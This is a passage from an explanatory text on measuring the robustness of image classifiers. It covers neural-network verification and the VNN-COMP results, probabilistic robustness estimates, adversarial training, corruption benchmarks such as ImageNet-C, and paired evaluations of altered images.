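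The lines introduce some slack. At z = 0, the upper line gives 0.5, but the true output is 0. Slack accumulates over many units and layers, and the final limit may be negative even though the classifier is robust. In that case, the verifier has neither proved that the label holds nor found a mistake.

### Branch and bound

Verifiers reduce the slack by splitting the problem into smaller cases, a method called branch and bound. Even plain intervals can prove the toy example this way. Cutting the range of x2 in half and bounding each half separately raises the lower limit on the score from −0.1 to 0. Cutting it into quarters raises the limit to 0.05 in every quarter, which is enough for the proof.

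A verifier can also split on a ReLU. The output is exactly 0 when z is negative and exactly z when z is positive, so that unit adds no slack in either case. If the lower limit is positive in both cases, the proof is complete. Otherwise the verifier splits the unresolved cases again. For ReLU networks, this eventually gives either a proof or a counterexample, but it may take a very long time because each split can double the number of cases. With 20 undecided units, there can be more than a million cases.

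### What verifiers can solve

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has measured progress since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool solves an instance by proving the property or by producing an input that violates it. It gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one, which discourages guessing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 sets of problems in the main track and 9 in an extended track. Seven tools finished the competition, and α,β-CROWN won. It combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors.

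It won again in 2026, against 12 other tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances (94%) in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

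The overall figure hides large differences between problems.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice given to pilots | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same label for a region containing reworded sentences | 1,080 | 100% |
| Photograph classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one and all pixels | 18 | 100% |
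| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 200 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 200 | 80% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 45 | 80%, all counterexamples |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after changes of one brightness level | 200 | 61.5% |

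Tools can now check the collision-avoidance properties much faster than before. When researchers first checked them, some instances took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within a time limit of under two minutes per instance.

A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. The photograph classifier has 138 million parameters, but some of the properties to be proved allow only a few pixels to change. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, but their internal operations are harder to bound with straight lines. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. However, the designers of that set had removed most images with adversarial examples, so a tool that issued false proofs would probably not have been penalised.

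The traffic sign results are the most worrying for a safety engineer. The best of these networks classified 96.45% of German test signs correctly, but the tools found adversarial examples for 36 of the 45 instances and proved robustness for none.

The competition also suggests that simple methods find most of the counterexamples, and that the extra computation in branch and bound goes mainly into proving that other cases have none. An entry called SuperSimple ran a gradient attack and then bound propagation without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% of the winner's total, but only 544 proofs, about a quarter of the winner's. The comparison is rough because SuperSimple produced results for fewer sets of problems.

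### From solved problems to robust images

Some of the 80% of CIFAR-100 instances that were solved are counterexamples, and the designers had left out images for which basic bound propagation was enough, so the networks are not necessarily robust on 80% of images. Certified accuracy is more useful. It is the share of all test images that the classifier gets right and for which a verifier proves local robustness.

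Ladner and colleagues report ordinary and certified accuracy for six networks trained to make proofs easier. One CIFAR-10 network classified 83.54% of the unaltered images correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 66.04% of the images at a radius of 2/255. A network of the same design, trained for a radius of 8/255, had an ordinary accuracy of 57.19% and a certified accuracy of 35.49% at that radius. A CIFAR-10 network with no robustness training classifies about 95% of the images correctly, so guarantees of this kind come with a large loss of ordinary accuracy.

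For a wider version of the network at 2/255, the verifier proved robustness for 60.28% of the test images and left another 14.33% unresolved, timing out after 1,000 seconds on each. The true share of locally robust images is therefore between 60.28% and 74.61%.

Certified accuracy is also a statistic, even though each proof is exact, because the proofs cover only the neighbourhoods of images already collected and labelled. It therefore has a margin of error, about 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 independent images by Hoeffding's inequality. Mu and Lim similarly describe certified accuracy as probabilistic.

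Verifiers can have bugs too. In 2026, the organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. To catch false proofs, one set of problems included hidden adversarial examples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find.

Rounding is another difficulty. Many verifiers are designed for exact arithmetic, but computers round their results and may add the same numbers in different orders. When a score is very close to zero, these differences can decide the label. The organisers therefore ran every counterexample with a fixed version of the software and did not penalise those that failed by 0.0001 or less. A manufacturer can't make that allowance, so its proof must either apply to the arithmetic of the computer in the vehicle or leave enough margin to cover the rounding.

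### Estimating how common wrong answers are

Random sampling replaces the yes-or-no question with a proportion. The probabilistic robustness of a classifier f at an input x with correct label y is

PR(x) = Pr(f(x + δ) = y),

where δ is a random perturbation that stays within the ball. The tester has to choose its distribution. A common choice is uniform noise, which changes each pixel value by an independent amount, with all amounts up to ε equally likely.

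In the toy classifier with the constant 1.9, the score is 2·x1 − 1.9, which is negative whenever x1 is below 0.95. The attack showed that this region exists, but not how large it is. The region covers a quarter of the square, so the probabilistic robustness under uniform noise is 75%.

The two measures can be very far apart when an input has thousands of values. Suppose that raising any of an image's 3,072 values by some amount raises a score by the same amount. An attack can move every value by ε in the harmful direction and change the score by 3,072ε. Uniform noise between −ε and ε moves some values up and others down, so most of the effect cancels. The typical change (the standard deviation) is only 32ε, which is 96 times smaller, and random noise would essentially never change the score as much as the attack does.

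Experiments show the same contrast. Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. It classified no images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. When uniform noise of up to 0.03 was added to pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 8 of 256 levels), the network kept the correct label 97.64% of the time on images it had classified correctly without noise.

The earlier arithmetic for a test with no failures applies here. It takes about three million random perturbations of a single image, all classified correctly, to show with 95% confidence that the classifier gets fewer than one in a million wrong.

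### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting estimates very small probabilities with far fewer draws than plain random sampling. The technique dates from 1951, and Webb and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2019. It needs a measure of how close each perturbed image is to a mistake. One such measure, s, is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The classifier is wrong when s reaches zero.

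The method starts with, say, 1,000 random perturbations and calculates s for each. It keeps the 100 with the highest values and sets a level, L1, at the lowest value among them. It then copies these 100 until there are 1,000 again and changes each copy at random many times, rejecting any change that would bring s below L1. If done properly, this produces an approximately random sample of all perturbations with s above L1. The method then keeps the top 100 of the new sample, sets a higher level, L2, in the same way, and repeats the process until the level reaches zero.

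Each round keeps one perturbation in ten. If it takes six rounds to reach zero, the estimated probability of a wrong answer is

Pr(s ≥ 0) = Pr(s ≥ L1) × Pr(s ≥ L2 | s ≥ L1) × … × Pr(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L5) = (1/10)^6,

or one in a million. Every factor is large enough to estimate from 1,000 samples.

If the copies in each round were independent, the typical error of the estimate would be about 23%. Direct sampling would need about 18.5 million draws to match that error. In practice, the copies need many random changes to become nearly independent of their originals, but even with 100 changes per copy in each round, the calculation runs the network only about half a million times.

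The method works best when s rises gradually towards the mistakes. If the mistakes lie in a small region surrounded by images with low values of s, the early rounds may discard every perturbation that could have led there. The estimate would then be too low, with no sign of the error. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, lists later estimators that use the network's gradients to sample more efficiently, and others that combine simple sampling with inequalities such as Hoeffding's. The second group gives formal confidence limits but needs more draws when failures are rare.

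### What robust training changes

Developers can train a network for either kind of robustness. Adversarial training runs an attack on the training images and trains the network to label the altered images correctly. Methods aimed at probabilistic robustness mostly add random noise instead. Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods across seven data sets, using 229 trained networks of ten designs.

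In most cases, adversarial training improved both kinds of robustness, and it improved probabilistic robustness more than methods designed to improve it did. The table gives some results for one network design on CIFAR-10. "AT-PR" is a hybrid method that searches for adversarial examples surrounded by many other misclassified inputs. The last two columns count only images the network classified correctly without noise.

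| Training method | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Probabilistic robustness, noise up to 0.03 | Probabilistic robustness, noise up to 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 76.19% |
| Uniform random noise | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 90.92% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 98.13% |
| Adversarial (projected gradient descent) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 97.89% |

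The advantage extended to other kinds of noise. With Gaussian noise at the 0.08 setting, the adversarially trained network scored 96.68%, while a network trained on Gaussian noise scored 92.23%. Adversarial training took about ten times as long as ordinary training.

Adversarial training also lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points. The last two columns leave out images that the network gets wrong before any noise is added, so a network can score higher by being right about fewer unaltered images. Multiplying these scores by the accuracy on unaltered images gives a rough figure for all images. With noise up to 0.03, the ordinary network is right about 92.6% of the time and the adversarially trained one about 83.5%. With noise up to 0.08, the adversarially trained network does better, at about 82.1% compared with 72.3%. A developer who expects only slight, random noise would be better off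 with ordinary training, or with training on random noise, which gives 93.3% at the lower noise level.

Zhang and colleagues tentatively suggest that there may be little practical need for separate training methods for probabilistic robustness. The figures for all images support this only where the noise is strong or an attacker is present. Their results also show that measuring robustness on training data can overstate it. Under a 20-step attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher on the training images than on the test images.

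*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) helps explain why the two kinds of robustness improve together. It derives a lower bound on probabilistic robustness and shows that raising this bound amounts to a weighted form of adversarial training. The weight of each adversarial example falls exponentially as its error grows, so training concentrates less on the most extreme cases. In the paper's experiments, this weighting consistently improved probabilistic robustness.

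### When nobody knows the noise

Probabilistic robustness depends on the distribution of the noise, which testers rarely know. For the toy classifier with the constant 1.9, robustness is 75% under uniform noise. It falls to 0% under a fault that always lowers x1 by between 0.06 and 0.1, even though the fault keeps the input inside the same square.

In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose taking the lowest probabilistic robustness over a set of possible distributions. If the set includes every distribution within the ball, one of them always produces the worst perturbation, so the new measure equals worst-case robustness. With a smaller set, it lies between worst-case robustness and the probabilistic robustness under any one distribution in the set.

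One method measures how often a classifier keeps the correct label under harmful noise, which it trains a small network to generate. The noise comes from a mixture of a few Gaussian distributions at low resolution and is then enlarged to the size of the image. For one CIFAR-10 network and a radius of 16/255, the classifier kept the correct label 97.21% of the time under uniform noise, 95.28% under Gaussian noise, 76.29% under the learned noise and 0% under AutoAttack.

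The researchers describe the result as a conservative estimate of how robust the classifier is "at least", but their own comparisons show that it is not a guaranteed minimum. The same network scored 64.88% when the learned noise could depend only on the correct label, and 76.27% when it could also depend on the image. Noise that may depend on the image can always ignore it, so the true minimum in the second setting can't be higher than 64.88%, and the search must have stopped before reaching it. Like an attack, the method can show that a figure based on uniform noise is too optimistic, but not that it has found the worst case.

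### Worst case or average case

Researchers disagree about which measure should count as evidence of safety, and the answer depends largely on whether someone is trying to cause a mistake. If a network mislabels one in a million of the images close to an image of a stop sign, random noise will rarely produce a mistake, but an attacker who can calculate the network's gradients will probably find one in seconds. Worst-case robustness is the relevant measure against such an attacker, and Zhao accordingly links it to security.

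Probabilistic robustness still helps in estimating the risk from less capable attackers, such as those Wang and colleagues mention who only try random noise. If one random perturbation in a million succeeds, such an attacker would need about three million attempts for a 95% chance of success. That may be impractical on the road but easy with a copy of the classifier on a laptop.

Without an attacker, nothing steers the noise towards the classifier's mistakes. Zhao argues that worst-case evaluation is then often unnecessary, because safety engineers need to keep the risk below an acceptable level, not eliminate it. For example, random noise of up to 0.03 changed only about 2% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's correct answers, even though its worst-case score was 0%. Mu and Lim add that failing the worst-case measure doesn't show whether an image has one misclassified neighbour or many.

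Worst-case evidence is useful even when nobody is attacking, because a proof requires no assumption about the noise except that it stays inside the ball. If a verifier can prove that every image in the ball gets the correct label, the probabilistic robustness is also 100%, whether the noise is uniform or comes from vibration, a failing sensor or anything else.

Rare mistakes can also add up. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If each frame had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a wrong label, the classifier would make a mistake about every nine hours. A few thousand random samples around each image are too few to distinguish this classifier from a much safer one, so efficient methods for rare events matter.

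Mu and Lim criticise the way researchers usually report probabilistic robustness. A common summary is the share of images for which at least 99% of perturbations keep the correct label. Someone has to justify the 99%, and because each image's result comes from a finite sample, there is also a confidence level to choose. Their alternative, tower robustness, is the chance that the classifier is right when a tester picks an image at random and then picks a random neighbour of it. This needs no threshold, though it still needs a radius and a distribution for the noise. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on it. Tower robustness also has a direct connection to the failure probability per input: subtracting it from 1 gives the failure probability when the inputs are slightly noisy versions of the test images. (A later section weights local results by how often each kind of input occurs in use.)

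The choice of measure therefore depends on what causes the perturbation. An average over random noise is misleading if the cause can respond to the classifier's weaknesses, as an attacker can. Otherwise, the average is more informative, provided the tester has good evidence about the noise.

### Fog and new viewpoints

Small pixel balls exclude most of what happens to a camera on the road. A crude model of fog mixes every pixel with white:

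new value = (1 − t) × old value + t,

where values run from 0 to 1 and t is the density of the fog. With t = 0.2, a black pixel rises by 51 levels out of 255, far outside a ball that allows 8. A change of viewpoint is even more extreme in these terms. If the camera turns just enough to shift the image by one pixel, a pixel at the boundary between black and white can change by all 255 levels, although a person would see the same picture. A proof for the small ball covers neither change.

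Enlarging the ball doesn't solve the problem. At a radius of 0.5, the ball around every image contains the same uniform grey image. The classifier can give that image only one label, so it can't be robust on both a stop sign and a speed-limit sign. Even at much smaller radii, the ball contains images that no weather or camera would produce, and a classifier may fail on those while handling real fog well.

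It is better to describe the change by its own parameters. Fog in the formula above depends on a single number, t, so a verifier can treat t as the input and check whether the label is correct for every t from 0 to 0.2. The 2026 competition included two sets of problems similar to this one.

One of them, MetaRoom, concerns networks that recognise indoor objects from a moving camera. Its designers used a three-dimensional scan to work out how far each pixel could change as the camera moved or turned. The winning verifier solved 99 of the 100 instances, with 93 proofs and 6 counterexamples. But the movements were tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees in either direction. At that size, it would take 500 proofs to cover one centimetre of movement along a single line, 2,000 to cover one degree of rotation, and a million to cover every combination of the two. A real camera can also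 move and turn in other directions.

The other set used a generative model, a network that produces images, to slant handwritten digits in different ways. Six tools solved all 72 instances, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to the other 8. The proofs cover every image that the generative model can produce within the chosen range of settings. Their relevance to real slanted handwriting depends on how well the model imitates it.

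Sampling is easier to extend because it needs only a program that generates the altered images, not one that a verifier can analyse. Zhao lists two methods that estimate probabilistic robustness under changes such as rotation and translation. A tester could do the same with fog by drawing densities at random, but would need to know how often each density occurs. The realism of the images also matters. The simple formula whitens near and distant objects equally, whereas real fog hides a distant pedestrian long before it hides the car in front.

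## Controlled tests with altered and re-collected images

Fog in real traffic usually comes with other changes, such as wet roads, slower cars and headlights in the daytime. If a classifier makes more mistakes on foggy days, the error count alone doesn't show which change caused them. In a controlled test, testers isolate one factor, such as fog density, by changing it alone in images with known labels. They keep the labels fixed and measure how the classifier's responses change. The usual measure is the accuracy drop, the accuracy on the original images minus the accuracy on the altered ones.

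A program can alter millions of images with little effort and by exact amounts. Photographing a picture again with a real camera takes more work, but it includes effects that no program imitates well. Testers can also collect new images of the same classes, although many small things then change at once. All three kinds of test need labels that stay correct. For example, fog added to an image labelled "pedestrian" must not be so thick that nobody could see the pedestrian.

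### ImageNet-C

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich set the pattern for these tests in 2019 with ImageNet-C. They started with the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and applied 15 corruptions to each image:

- Gaussian, shot and impulse noise,
- defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur,
- snow, frost, fog and changed brightness,
- changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

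Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, which gives 75 altered copies of every photograph and 3.75 million altered images in all. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked developers not to train on these corruptions, so that the test would measure how classifiers respond to unfamiliar ones.

Some corruptions are much harder than others. To put them on a common scale, the benchmark divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E(s, c) is the error rate under corruption c at severity s, then

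corruption error for c = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c), with both sums over the five severities.

The mean corruption error is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, scored 76.7%.

A low score can mean that damage to the images has little effect on a network's accuracy, or that the network was more accurate to begin with. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore calculated a second version of the score, which first subtracts each network's error rate on undamaged images. ResNet-50 scored about 105% on this version, slightly worse than AlexNet. It made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on damaged images only because it was more accurate to begin with, and the damage reduced its accuracy slightly more than AlexNet's.

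Neither score is a failure probability, because the average gives snow and JPEG compression equal weight. A car in a warm city may compress every frame but never drive through snow.

### Collecting the test set again

Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested in 2019 whether ImageNet classifiers would do as well on a new test set built by the original method. They took candidate photographs from the same website and period, and asked paid workers which ones showed each class. They chose 10,000 images that the workers had selected about as often as the original ones. Accuracy on the new images was 11 to 14 percentage points lower. On a similarly rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

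Sampling error can't explain the drop in accuracy on the new images, because the margin of error for 10,000 images is only about 1.4 points. Repeated use of the old test set is not a good explanation either. If developers had tuned their networks to its particular images, the most heavily tuned networks should have lost their lead on the new ones, but the ranking hardly changed.

The most likely cause of the drop is that the new images were slightly harder. When Recht and colleagues kept only the images that workers had selected most often, the drop disappeared. Logan Engstrom and colleagues later found a bias in the matching. A limited number of workers judged each image, so some unclear images received many votes by chance. The new pool of candidates contained more unclear images than ImageNet, so a high vote count in that pool was more likely to be due to chance. After Engstrom and colleagues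 corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

For a safety engineer, the size of the effect matters more than its cause. Two careful teams followed the same written procedure, yet error rates on their test sets differed by more than ten percentage points. A description such as "photographs of 1,000 kinds of object" leaves out details that can change the error rate by far more than the statistical margin of error.

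### How newer models do

Progress on ImageNet-C depends heavily on the type of network. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, report that an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 39.2% of the corrupted images correctly. They found that the first layers' responses to corruption are steadiest early in training. Resetting those layers to an earlier state partway through training raised the accuracy to 43.1%, and a stronger training recipe brought it to 46.5%.

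Large models trained on far more images do much better. Meta's DINOv3, released in August 2025, has 6.7 billion parameters. With a simple classifier on top, it gets about 88% of the original ImageNet validation images right and about 81% of the re-collected ones. Its mean corruption error is about 20%. Since AlexNet misclassifies about 79% of the corrupted images, DINOv3 misclassifies roughly 16% of them, compared with 12% of the undamaged ones. The training data for these large models probably included many blurred and compressed photographs, so the test no longer measures their response to unfamiliar damage in the way its designers intended.

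### Foundation models and ordinary editing

A vision foundation model turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs can use for tasks such as classification. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021, and two of Meta's DINOv2, from 2023. They applied nine ordinary edits to images at a range of strengths and measured how much the embeddings changed. They also measured the accuracy of two classifiers built on these models. The CLIP classifier compares the image with a caption for each class and needs no labelled examples. The DINOv2 classifier adds a final layer trained on labelled images.

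The table shows the average accuracy drop, in percentage points, for six of the edits. Food101 is a set of photographs of 101 dishes.

| Edit | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINOv2, Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without editing | 68.4% | 86.6% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| Contrast | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Fog | 2.4 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| JPEG compression | 3.3 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
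| Frost | 7.0 | 3.0 | 12.7 | 9.1 |
| Defocus | 8.3 | 4.4 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| Glass blur | 9.4 | 3.7 | 9.1 | 6.8 |

The most harmful edit depends on the images. Glass blur reduces CLIP's accuracy most on ImageNet, while frost reduces it most on photographs of food. The DINOv2 classifier loses three times as much accuracy to frost on food as on ImageNet, even though it is more accurate on unedited food. The drop on one set of images is therefore a poor guide to the drop on another. Comparing CLIP with DINOv2 also doesn't isolate the effect of the underlying model, because the two classifiers differ in their final stage too.

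Model size had no consistent effect on how much the embeddings moved when images were edited. The larger CLIP models' embeddings generally moved more, while the larger DINOv2 model's moved less.

### Models that take images and text

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) reports a much broader test of models that answer written questions about images. The test used 49 kinds of alteration, 42 at three strengths and seven that were either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. It covered 11 models with publicly available weights, using 869 questions from MMBench, which mostly require looking at the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which require more specialist reasoning. The main results are averages over nine of the models.

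How bad an altered image looked was a poor guide to how far scores fell. The mildest glass blur, which shuffles pixels over short distances, lowered MMBench scores by 8.1 points, while the strongest JPEG compression lowered them by less than one point in the two largest model families. Upsampling, a resizing operation, was the most damaging at full strength and lowered individual models' scores by 26 to 34 points. Glass blur did less harm as it became stronger. For the Qwen family, the drop was 7.0 points at the mildest setting, then 5.6 and then 4.1. Testers therefore can't check only the strongest setting and assume that the model handles milder ones.

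Turning the picture upside down lowered the score by 10.3 points, inverting its colours by 10.1, and mirroring it by 6.9. However, the researchers did not update the answer key, even though inverting the colours changes the right answer to a question about colour, and mirroring changes the right answer to a question about left and right. A model that described the altered picture correctly would lose marks on such questions.

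A model can also look robust because it barely uses the image. Saxena and colleagues tested for this by removing the images. Accuracy fell by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, where the models could often answer from the text alone. They therefore also divided each accuracy drop by the drop from removing the image. The strongest upsampling lowered accuracy by very different numbers of points on the two tests, but it removed similar shares of the benefit of having an image, 66% on MMBench and 73% on MMMU-Pro.

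### Following each image through the test

An accuracy drop is the difference between two totals, so it doesn't show how the responses to individual images changed. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) examines what testers can learn by linking each altered image to its original. Each linked pair falls into one of five response states. The last column of the table gives an invented example with 100 images.

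| Response state | Answer to the original | Answer to the altered copy | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained correctness | right | right | 72 |
| Harmful flip | right | wrong | 8 |
| Correction | wrong | right | 5 |
| Persistent error | wrong | the same wrong answer | 9 |
| Changed error | wrong | a different wrong answer | 6 |

The accuracy on the originals is 72 + 8 = 80%, and on the altered copies it is 72 + 5 = 77%. The 72 images that the classifier got right both times cancel out, so

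accuracy drop = harmful flips − corrections = 8% − 5% = 3%.

The alteration made the classifier fail on eight images that it had handled correctly and succeed on five that it had got wrong. Reporting only the three-point drop would leave out the new failures, and the five corrections don't make up for those if the failures are on pedestrians and the corrections are on parked cars. It would also leave out how unsteady the classifier is, since its answer changed on 19 of the 100 images.

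The distinction between the accuracy drop and the harmful flip rate matters most for mild alterations. Saxena and colleagues found that their mildest settings caused harmful flips on 1.8% of MMBench questions and corrections on 1.1%, so corrections offset more than half of the new failures in the accuracy drop. At the strongest settings, harmful flips rose to 6.3%, while corrections stayed below 2%. On images rephotographed from a screen, Wei and colleagues found harmful flips on 24.2% of images and corrections on only 1.6%. When the damage is this heavy, the accuracy drop nearly equals the harmful flip rate.

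Some testers start only with images that the model gets right, so altering them can't turn a wrong answer into a right one. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, blurred 100 images about which a large and a small model had both answered correctly, and each model then got three wrong. Three failures in 100 are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, so the test was too small to show whether the two models differ.

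Pairing each altered image with its original also makes the measured drop more precise, because both sets contain the same easy and hard images. For synthetic corruptions, Wei and colleagues found that the variance of the difference was about a third of what separate sets of images would give, so a paired test with 1,000 images is about as precise as a comparison between two separate sets of 3,000. The advantage shrinks when the alteration is severe, because the classifier's result on the original is then a poor predictor of its result on the altered copy.

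### Answers that the system would reject

Many systems act on a classifier's answer only if its highest score reaches a threshold. Altering an image can then do harm without changing the predicted label, by lowering a correct answer's score below the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and a classifier gets two images right, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6. After the alteration, it gets one right with a score of 0.6 and the other wrong with a score of 0.8. If it still gets the first image right, the system no longer accepts a correct answer that it used to accept. If it now gets the first image wrong, the system accepts a mistake where it used to accept a correct answer. The accuracy figures and the counts of the five states are the same in both cases.

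Wei and colleagues worked out how much of this ambiguity extra counts can remove when testers have all the scores and labels for the original and altered images, but no record of which altered image came from which original. They proved that once testers also know how many images in each class the classifier got right both times, the other counts don't further narrow the possible range of lost correct answers. Those other counts can narrow the range of accepted answers that became accepted mistakes, and did so in 195 of the 450 combinations of classifier and condition that the researchers checked. Considerable ambiguity often remained. For one classifier on one set of photographed prints, the share of lost correct answers could have been anywhere from 19.0% to 26.0%, and the true value was 23.2%. Testers can avoid the problem by recording which original each altered image came from.

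### From synthetic damage to real cameras

Synthetic corruptions are useful as safety evidence only to the extent that a classifier's performance on them predicts its performance on physical ones. Wei and colleagues tested this with 44 classifiers and two existing sets of recaptured images. One set contains photographs of ImageNet pictures displayed on a screen, taken under 54 combinations of lighting and camera settings. The other contains photographs of printed copies, taken under 162 combinations. Both sets used the same 1,000 original pictures. The researchers also applied nine synthetic corruptions to these originals, each at two severities.

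They called a recapture condition mild if the classifiers' average accuracy under it was at least 40%, regardless of how the photographs looked. By this definition, 44 of the screen conditions and 51 of the print conditions were mild.

The synthetic corruptions disturbed the classifiers less than even these mild conditions did. They caused a harmful flip or a correction on 9.3% of images, compared with 16.0% for mild screen recaptures and 32.3% for mild prints. A team that relied on the synthetic figure would have underestimated the rate for mild prints by a factor of more than three.

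Synthetic results were more useful for predicting which images would fail. For each image that a classifier had classified correctly, the researchers averaged the score of the correct class over the 18 synthetic conditions. They ranked each classifier's images by this average and counted how many of the physical failures were among the lowest 20%. The table compares this ranking with other ways of choosing the same number of images.

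| How testers choose the 20% | Failures found, mild screen recaptures | Failures found, mild prints |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20% | 20% |
| Lowest score on the original image | 58% | 36% |
| Lowest average score under 18 small shifts, rotations and similar changes | 60% | 37% |
| Lowest average score under 18 synthetic corruptions | 67% | 45% |
| Best possible choice | 88% | 64% |

Even a perfect ranking can't reach 100%, because in many conditions more than a fifth of the images fail. As a rough example, if a classifier gets 450 of the originals right, about 75 of these would fail under a typical mild screen condition. Photographing the 90 riskiest images would find about 50 of the failures, compared with about 43 if testers ranked the images by the score on the original and 15 if they chose at random.

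The information is specific to each image. When the researchers gave each image the synthetic result of another image from the same class, the ranking became little better than chance, so knowing which classes the classifier is weak on would not have been enough. A team may not need all 18 conditions. Six chosen at random gave 81% of the improvement over the original score for screens and 92% for prints.

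The advantage nearly disappeared in harsher conditions. Under the harshest, more than 90% of the images failed, so the choice of images hardly mattered, and the ranking of failures on prints was close to chance. The study also covers only one pool of 1,000 pictures. Two people were due to review a sample of the recaptured images, but the reviews were still pending at publication, so some "failures" may be photographs that nobody could recognise.

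Some of the original labels are also doubtful. For 473 images with revised labels from an earlier project, the revision rejected about 10% of the original labels. Using the revised labels lowered the harmful flip rate for screen recaptures from 24.2% to 22.0%.

This kind of ranking helps a team find failures, but it distorts any estimate of how often they happen. On mild prints, about 36% of all the images fail, but roughly 80% of the images it selects would fail. A team that needs a failure rate also has to photograph a random sample.

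### When accuracy on one test predicts accuracy on another

Results under synthetic corruption can also help predict a classifier's overall accuracy. Wei and colleagues fitted a formula to some groups of classifiers and used it to predict the accuracy of the remaining group on mild recaptures. Predictions based only on accuracy on undamaged images were off by an average of 4.87 points for screens and 6.62 for prints. Adding the accuracy and scores under synthetic corruption reduced these errors to 2.69 and 3.03 points. Adding details of the individual flips gave mixed results.

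Accuracy on undamaged images is a strong starting point because of a regularity that John Miller and colleagues described in 2021, in *Accuracy on the Line*. They plotted the accuracy of many classifiers on an original test set against their accuracy on a shifted one. For many shifts, including the re-collected ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images, the points lay close to a straight line. The axes use a scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%:

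z(accuracy on shifted data) ≈ a × z(accuracy on original data) + b,

where z converts a percentage into the corresponding point on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes about 1.96. For the re-collected ImageNet images, each extra point of accuracy on the old test brought slightly more than one point on the new one. More accurate networks therefore had smaller drops, and DINOv3's gap of about seven points continues that trend.

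Testers can measure a few classifiers under the new condition and use the line to predict how the rest will perform. The line also gives a fairer definition of robustness. A classifier is unusually robust if it lies above the line, since one on the line does only as well as its ordinary accuracy would suggest. Rohan Taori and colleagues applied this idea to 204 ImageNet models in 2020. They found that robustness to synthetic changes brought little extra robustness to natural ones, and that training on larger and more varied data helped most.

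Miller and colleagues found important exceptions, with much weaker relationships for some synthetic corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for microscope images of tissue from different hospitals. CLIP is a different kind of exception. One version matched a standard network's accuracy on ImageNet but recognised about 60% of a set of sketches, compared with 25% for the standard network. Zhouxing Shi and colleagues found in 2023 that the advantage of such models shrinks when the comparison also accounts for their accuracy on data like their own training images. The position of the line therefore depends partly on which test set counts as "ordinary".

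The line describes a trend across many classifiers, and D'Amour and colleagues' stress tests suggest that an individual classifier can fall some way below it. A typical error of two or three percentage points is small enough for choosing between candidates, but it is more than a hundred times the 0.02% failure probability in the earlier zero-failure example.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

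In a new operating condition, engineers often have plenty of images but no labels. In 2022, Saurabh Garg and colleagues proposed a simple way to estimate accuracy without labels. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of its labelled test images. The engineers find the score that 10% of those images fall below, say 0.7. If 25% of the unlabelled images from the new condition fall below 0.7, they estimate the error rate there at 25%. The estimate is right only if the scores keep the same relationship to mistakes. Garg and colleagues showed that no method can work for every shift, so every method has to make some assumption of this kind.

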